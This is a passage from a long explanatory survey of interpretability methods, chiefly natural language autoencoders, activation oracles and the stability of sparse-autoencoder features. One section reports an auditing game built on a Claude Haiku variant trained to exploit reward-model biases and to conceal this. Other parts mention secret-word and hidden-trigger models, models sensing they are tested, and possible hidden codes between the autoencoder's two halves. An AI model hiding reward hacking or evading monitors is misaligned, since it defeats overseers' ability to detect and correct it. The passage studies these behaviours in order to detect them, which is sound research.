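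The best-known system of this kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The verbalizer acts as the explainer and the reconstructor as the scorer. A detection score measures how well a description predicts when one unit is active, whereas the reconstructor's score measures how much of one activation the description preserves.

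Plain copies of the model can't do this. The untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense because a language model normally receives tokens, and an activation from one of its own later layers is an unfamiliar input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation of the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

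The main stage of training then repeats four steps:

1. The target model processes some text. The researchers take one token's activation, h, from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description, z.
3. The reconstructor reads z and produces a vector, ĥ.
4. The error, ‖h − ĥ‖², trains both models. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, so descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

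A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU used for transcoders. If h and ĥ both have length 1, the squared error is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. An angle of 30 degrees gives a squared error of 0.27. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.9, the FVE is then 1 − 0.27/0.9, or 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

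The main attraction of free-text descriptions is that researchers don't need to know what they are looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. The team suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

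Researchers can also edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Since the edited text contained "mouse", the difference may just have made that word more likely. In a second test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than a random change to the activation did, even though neither word names a number.

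Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the edit may act like an extra instruction in the prompt. The test would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief. This interpretation fits the experiment equally well. The original behaviour was also fragile, since the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

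### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic tested NLAs with an auditing game, in which an agent investigates a model that researchers have given a hidden motive. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that grade answers during training). For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

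The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish in its report that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

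The comparison with sparse autoencoders gave the NLA a slight advantage. Both tools were trained on generic text without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the Oxford study, which a sparse autoencoder lacks. Earlier work by Bricken and others found that auditing agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder if its training data included the documents. However, someone auditing a real model would also have its weights, so the NLA would have the same advantage in practice.

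Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several other limits:

- When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.
- The NLA helped auditors connect a habit to the motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.
- The result depended on the layer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the target mentioned particular biases, but not the general idea of reward-model bias.
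- The team added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. They tuned the grader on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then kept it fixed.

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. Even with the NLA, auditors failed at least 85 percent of the time, so the result is better evidence for using NLAs to find possible problems than for relying on them to conclude that a model has none.

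### Answering questions, and the end-to-end argument

An NLA writes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle instead answers questions, such as "What language is this text in?" It learns from cases where the answer is known. For example, when a prompt asks the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, the oracle receives a later activation and learns to answer a question about the conversation.

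The oracle can also guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. When they asked why a model had given a certain answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They find such fabrications harder to detect than an NLA's because the oracle can fit them to the question.

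The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* makes the general case for training models to do this work. Its position falls between that of researchers such as Nanda who want measurable progress on safety tasks and that of researchers who want a complete, bottom-up understanding of a network. It proposes choosing a task, such as predicting the result of an intervention, that a model could do well only by learning something important about a network's internals. Researchers would train an assistant on this task with a great deal of data and design it so that people could extract what it had learned.

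On this view, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, not because they resolve superposition. A list of active features is one way to pass information from a machine to a person, and the essay suggests that logical formulas might work better because they can show how concepts combine. A dictionary's features therefore do not have to be the network's own units, as long as people can understand them and answers based on them are correct.

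The essay's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses the target's activations into a sparse set of concepts, and a separate decoder sees only those concepts. The system first learns to predict the target's output on web text, then to answer people's questions. Suppose the active concepts are "nurse", "medication" and "dose", and the decoder answers that the user is a pilot. A researcher could see that nothing on the list supports this, whereas an ordinary oracle provides no such list to check. But the check depends on the concepts' labels. The decoder could have learned to use the "dose" concept for something its label doesn't mention, in which case a correct answer might look unsupported or a wrong one supported.

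Some evidence suggests that training directly on such tasks works. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source, but training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. The predictions came from the models' own transcripts, and the study does not claim that the models examined their internal states. It therefore supports the choice of task more than the idea that the assistant has to understand the network.

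### Details that the text never contained

An NLA's descriptions often include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about a passage against its text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

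Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness lies in the score itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another language model changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and the reconstructor rebuilt activations from both versions. Activations rebuilt from the original descriptions were closer to the real ones than those rebuilt from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They were closer than those rebuilt from the changed descriptions only 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

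Training does little about false claims because they barely increase the reconstruction error. The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees from the real activation, and a false claim added 0.06 degrees on average. By the formula above, that raises the error from 0.1456 to 0.1464, or about half a percent. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees, which raises the error by about 17 percent. The verbalizer's reward therefore depends far more on wording than on whether one detail is right.

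Denamganaï's test covered only 35 conversations for the one-claim changes, and it relied on the original descriptions being true. Some of the original claims may have been false, in which case changing them would not be expected to make the reconstruction worse. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, avoids this problem. They warm-started one NLA with implausible descriptions, and its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. A language model judged only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard NLA. If rebuilding favoured true descriptions, this gap in plausibility should have closed.

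One remedy is to reward accuracy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 training steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the passage and against several continuations that the target model wrote. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But when they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Claude also ignored claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. It is still unknown whether greater accuracy about the text carries over to those claims.

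### Hidden codes and copied text

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, and the error they minimize doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are readable English, so they could develop a code that people would misread. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

If the finished NLAs relied on such a code, rewriting their descriptions should destroy much of the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï got a similar result on the Qwen NLA, where the median paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1 percent of the distance to one from another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent, so word order carries some information. About 5 percent of the paraphrases did much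 more damage, and a reader could not have identified them.

There is little sign so far of a private code, but a simpler shortcut is to copy the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Much of a good score can therefore come from repeating text that a researcher could already read. Bazzani and Mossing say that the copying has not hurt the NLA much on their other tests.

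### Reading the activation or guessing from context

Researchers may learn nothing new about the model even from a true description. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could work out roughly what the text was about and guess the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the NLAs' progress. Denamganaï cites Li and colleagues, who found that models could pass existing tests of such systems using the transcript alone, and that the describing models often reported their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

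The auditing game has this problem too, because the verbalizer's own weights held knowledge of the Oxford study. But the descriptions depended on the layer, which is some evidence that the verbalizer was reading the activations. If the later-layer NLAs also started from the target's weights, they had the same knowledge, yet their descriptions did not mention reward-model bias. Earlier researchers had found features for that idea near the middle of the model and none at later layers, which matches the NLAs' descriptions.

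Bazzani and Mossing offer a more direct reply. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate with an NLA's descriptions than with the text itself for almost all of the 32 ways they asked the question. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen usable information that it could not report when asked about the text. This does not prove that Qwen had already inferred these facts. The verbalizer could have inferred them instead, and its warm start used descriptions by a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader would have needed the descriptions less.

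Activation oracles give mixed results. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares an oracle with a language model that received the same tokens but no activations. The oracle had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, up to a maximum of 1) of 0.38 for predicting the next tokens in a model's reasoning and 0.45 for the previous ones. The language model scored 0.30 and 0.20, so the activations apparently helped. But the post also reports that when the oracle had to predict which of two answers a model was about to give, its AUC was only 0.55, barely above chance.

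Context matters most when the question is what a model believes. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when researchers changed activations linked to being tested, and it tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. These tests rule out a verbalizer that mentions evaluations at random, but Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would behave the same way. To separate a belief from its cues, researchers would need to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

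If descriptions contain information that the transcript lacks, they should help someone who already has the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from NLAs or oracles when an agent had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but linked the two causally for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect.

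### Language as the unit

Free-text descriptions still require choosing a piece of the network. A standard NLA describes one token's activation at one layer, and that choice affects what it can reveal. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on.

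The best number of tokens to average activations over also varied. Averaging over more tokens made the secret words harder to recover, because they appeared mostly at the start of the answer. It also made signs that a model had made up a fact easier to find, until the window grew wider than the made-up passage.

Within a description, the claim is the natural unit because researchers check, delete or edit individual claims. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports, based on word-analogy tests, that the mapping from activations to language has compositional structure. If that holds widely, claims could work somewhat like features from a dictionary with no fixed size. But a claim has no activation of its own at each token, and two wordings of the same claim give different vectors. The verbalizer may also produce different claims each time it describes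 the same activation. Researchers therefore can't follow a claim through the network the way they follow a feature in an attribution graph.

Words may also be unable to express some information well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot put into words, though other methods can detect the trigger. Descriptions may also lose information that words can express. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and a model's method in mathematics problems, while the rebuilt activations kept improving. They suggest that details more important for rebuilding the activations had replaced less important ones.

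The compute required also limits the method. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the team used an attribution graph of sparse dictionary features, which showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was already active on the original problem.

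## Do dictionary features belong to the network?

The attribution graph used to check the sum 491 relied on a dictionary feature for "ends with 91". A dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features, but those features don't have to match anything the network uses. An explainer could therefore accurately describe a feature that exists only in the dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define what it would take for a dictionary to have found the network's own units. They call a set of units canonical if it has three properties:

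- It is unique, so no other set would do equally well.
- It is complete, so it includes every feature that an explanation of the network needs.
- Its units are atomic, so none of them breaks down into simpler ones.

Neurons are unique and complete by construction, so researchers disagree only about whether each one is atomic. A dictionary could lack all three properties. If two dictionaries trained on the same activations contain different features, they can't both be the network's own list. A researcher who trained only one wouldn't notice the problem.

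### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 small. To compare two of them, they moved features from the larger into the smaller and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked the information that the new feature carries. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

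Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller dictionary but only from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features may be less atomic, because the sparsity penalty favours combined features and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, and a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with room for nine could instead have one feature for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square would activate only one.

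The team tested whether real features are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time when given only the descriptions of the feature's parts.

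This evidence is weaker than it looks. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough match would usually be enough to pick the right one. The simpler entries also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45 percent could include something specific to Einstein. Even a perfect breakdown would describe only the geometry of the directions and not how the network computes with them. A network could place Einstein near other scientists because the same facts apply to them, and still use one unit for him.

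The simpler entries resembled the features of small dictionaries, so Leask and colleagues concluded that large dictionaries combine the features of small ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, a network builds every activation from a fixed set of atomic features, and a dictionary that is too small has to merge several of them. One feature in their dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in their dictionary of 131,072. Similarity between feature directions can't settle the dispute alone, because a direction close to several others could be their sum or a component they share.

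Peng and colleagues argue for a fixed stock of features because they think the alternatives are wasteful. They imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word that takes the sidewalk away, so the combined word saves nothing once trees and sidewalks also appear separately. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations consist of atomic features, only a few at a time and in enough different combinations, then any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

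They also prove that, as a dictionary grows, it should keep the features for the most common concepts and add rarer ones, provided that the number of active features is right. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. About 70 percent of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead of directions, the share was 60 percent for one model and 66 percent for the other. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

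This is the best evidence so far that some of what dictionaries find doesn't depend on their size. However, an embedding is a model's final output, which no later layer uses, so the result doesn't show that features inside a language model persist to the same degree, or that the network uses the ones that do.

### Random starting weights and training data

We should expect some disagreement between dictionaries of different sizes because their tasks differ, but two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights have the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such pairs and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

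For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 percent of features were shared between runs. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, the share was 42 percent. Adding more runs increased the overlap slowly, and after nine, about 35 percent of a Pythia dictionary's features still appeared in no other run.

Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unshared features were easy to explain too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. A good score therefore doesn't mean that a second training run would find the same feature.

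Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap among 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. Just over half of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in 5 percent or fewer. These dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, which tends to increase the overlap, and the team compared only directions, not encoder weights. The share of features that recur therefore depends partly on the set-up, so no single percentage applies to dictionaries in general.

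The features that seldom recurred also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details of the text. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features. The stable share fell sharply when the team used a GPT-2 with random weights, so recurrence seems to reflect something the network learned. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders are consistent with this, since many of their recurring features matched neurons.

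Even the unstable features are not simply noise. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and only the individual directions within it changed. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one run learns three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run learns these:

- (0.67, 0.67, −0.33)
- (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)
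- (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67)

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so each feature in one set is a weighted sum of features in the other. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They confined 20 features to a two-dimensional region and left 80 others unrestricted. The 80 recurred almost every time. The dictionaries also found the region, but the 20 features within it recurred only about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim that all instability in real networks has this cause. Where it does, the region, but not the individual features, may belong to the network, and an explainer that labels one of those features is describing an arbitrarily chosen direction.

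In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because the stable structure may lie at a higher level than the one where a method happened to find something interpretable.

More training data makes features more repeatable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied smaller amounts of data, comparing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows two kinds of agreement with the reference. The looser kind requires only that a feature's encoder weights and its direction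 are matched to the same reference feature, while the strict kind also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features over a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, loose | BatchTopK, strict | ReLU, loose | ReLU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
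| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was often close to the reference by 25 million tokens, so the diminishing returns in the paper's title apply to reconstruction. Strict agreement was still rising quickly at 50 million tokens, when a BatchTopK dictionary could reconstruct the activations about as well as the reference even though fewer than a third of its features were strict matches.

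The looser kind of agreement means little by itself, since one of the pairs it produced matched a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. The strict figures may also be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues display, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Independent runs would probably agree less.

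Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different selections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, and found that 26 to 59 percent of the features matched between any two dictionaries. To check that the selections weren't simply alike, they repeated the comparison with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Typically about 1 percent of those directions matched, and at most 15 percent did. Sparse features therefore depend less on the training text than principal components do, but a large part of each dictionary still depends on the researcher's choice of text.

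### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity requirement affects which features a dictionary learns, and it can do so in ways unrelated to the network. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* by asking which features respond to the first letter of a word.

Chanin and colleagues sometimes found that a concept had split across features. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Researchers often see a broad feature in a small dictionary become several narrower ones in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as much of a problem, because the narrower features are still easy to recognise and someone who wants the broad concept can combine them.

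Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma dictionary had a feature that seemed to respond to tokens starting with "S" and classified them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't activate on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature for forms of the word "short" activated instead. Its direction included about a fifth as much "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount.

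Interventions confirmed that the model relied on this contribution. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to give the right first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why a dictionary would learn this. If (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for whatever else is particular to "short", then every "short" token has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features at 1, for an L1 norm of 2. But if the "short" feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation alone at 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then be 0 on these tokens, because the "short" feature already includes the S direction. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation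 perfectly, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower.

This works because "short" never occurs without its first letter. Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data with four known features. The dictionaries recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the same kind of exception when one feature occurred only with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation, and found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

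Nothing suggests that Gemma itself makes an exception for "short", so the boundary of this feature clearly belongs to the dictionary and not to the network. An automated explainer would reasonably write "tokens that start with S", and a test would reveal the mistake only if it included one of the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features that people might use to watch for bias or deception, where an unnoticed exception could matter a great deal.

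They doubt that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity alone would solve the problem. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, because their theory predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. In their tests, the best feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so an overly tight limit had probably caused it. Across letter prefixes, places and biological species, the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories.

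These results don't rule out absorption in large dictionaries, because a feature can have a good F1 score and still miss some words. A feature that responds to 95 out of 100 S-words and nothing else has an F1 score of 0.97, but "short" could be among the five it misses.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Most of the arguments so far assume that each concept has its own direction, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the larger the activation along that direction. Some concepts don't seem to work this way. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites studies in which language models represented the days of the week as a loop and the position of a character in a line of text as a smooth curve.

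The loop resembles the earlier illustration of superposition, which spaced five concepts evenly around a circle. The order of those concepts was arbitrary, with taxes next to violins, but the order of the days is part of what the network represents. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal distances, each day is one-seventh of a turn from the next, and a network could work out "two days after Saturday" by rotating Saturday's point two-sevenths of a turn.

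A dictionary might represent the loop with seven features, one for each day. All seven labels could be correct, and a reader would still not learn that the network arranges the days in a circle. An explainer that is given one feature at a time cannot discover this.

The shape also matters for steering. On this circle, Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where the network never represents a day. The midpoint along the curve falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, as expected.

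Goodfire tested this difference on a model of the "mountain car", a standard simulation of a car in a valley between two hills. The model receives an image of the car and an action, and predicts the next image. Its activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled, because the line passed through regions that the model couldn't handle. Some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car suddenly jumped to the position represented there.

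This is a small model of a simple physical system, so it shows that straight-line steering can fail but doesn't tell us how often it fails in language models. Goodfire acknowledges that linear methods are surprisingly powerful.

The company also gives an example from the activations of a language model, where words that sound like "-ore" lie along a curve. The curve runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder needed 23 features to reconstruct it. None of the features' automated labels mentions rhyme or sound. They include words that begin with "Port", the token "Horde" in gaming contexts, and descriptions of the sides of triangles.

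Many of these labels may correctly describe what activates each feature, but the explanation still fails because the concept belongs to the group of features rather than to any one of them.

### The atomic interpretable unit test

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what features are for, which is to attribute a model's behaviour to things that people can understand. Features that serve this purpose form what they call an atomic interpretable unit basis, and they derive five requirements for it:

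- No two features represent the same concept.
- The features together cover every concept.
- Each feature represents only one concept.
- Every feature is sometimes active.
- Only a few features are active on any input.

Unlike Leask and colleagues' definition, this list doesn't require the features to be the only possible set, so two quite different dictionaries could both satisfy it.

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang reported results for more than 600 dictionaries. They paid special attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of a dictionary's total activation. In the typical dictionary, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of features supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on each input. A mistake about one of these ten would distort far more explanations than one about a rare feature, but an ordinary average gives both mistakes the same weight.

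To score an explanation, they gave a language model three passages on which the feature had low, medium and high activations, and asked it to rank them by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The language model was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap was larger for TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, at 5 to 6 points, while JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries showed no significant gap. That may be only because the JumpReLU and Gated versions tested had many features active at once. Allowing longer explanations didn't remove the gap.

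Dominant features also had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, counting directions with a cosine above 0.7. Some of these duplicates came from what Zhang and Wang call sharding, in which several features write the same thing in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens in the sample and the second on 57, with only 7 in common, so an explainer would describe them as separate units. But judged by their effects, they are close to being one unit. Their directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made the same word, "aim", more likely by a similar amount.

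The overall gap of 2.3 points is small and may not reflect anything about the network. Dominance measures a feature's share of the dictionary's own activations, and a very active feature can have little effect on the output. Dominant features therefore may not be the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, although Zhang and Wang describe them that way. Still, the result shows that the features people will meet most often in explanations are slightly harder to explain than an ordinary average suggests.

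### Whether the units have to be unique

Some researchers have responded to these findings by changing how they train dictionaries. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian dolls, consists of nested groups of features, and each group has to rebuild the activations using only its own features. In Ghosh and colleagues' version with 16,384 features, the smallest group has 512, the next has 1,536, and so on up to the full dictionary. The idea is that a group of 512 is too small to include a separate feature for a word like "short", so its feature for "starts with S" would have to cover that word as well.

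Nesting doesn't solve every problem. In Zhang and Wang's test, the dominant features of Matryoshka dictionaries scored 4 points below the others, nearly as large a gap as for TopK. A related method, HierarchicalTopK, nests the number of active features instead, so that a dictionary has to rebuild each activation well with only its few strongest features and also with more of them. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with other types in GPT-2:

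| Type of dictionary | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

In this comparison, the more repeatable types rebuilt the activations less well. Building a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across many runs avoided most of this loss in accuracy. But repeatability doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the network. Absorption follows from the training objective, so every run could learn the same mistaken exception for "short".

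Describing groups of features deals more directly with concepts that no single feature captures. Goodfire reports that it can reconstruct curves from sets of dictionary features. Leask and colleagues cite a study by Engels and others in which a cluster of features in a GPT-2 dictionary formed a cycle when used to reconstruct the activations for weekday names. If the regions that groups cover are more stable than the individual features, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, groups may be better units to explain.

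It is hard to tell which features belong together. The labels don't help much, since nobody would group "Horde" with the sides of triangles from their descriptions. Peng and colleagues used activations instead, looking for narrow features that are active mostly when a broader one is. They found 114,762 such pairs in their largest dictionary for one model, some of which form a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. This method works for hierarchies, but it would not find a loop such as the days of the week, because no day is a broader category that includes another.

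Others accept that the units are not unique but argue that they don't need to be. Paulo and Belrose propose treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. The evidence partly supports this view. Common features that recur across sizes and runs probably reflect something the network has learned, even if their exact boundaries depend on the dictionary. If a researcher uses such a feature to find a real problem in a model, it doesn't matter much that another dictionary would have divided the concept differently.

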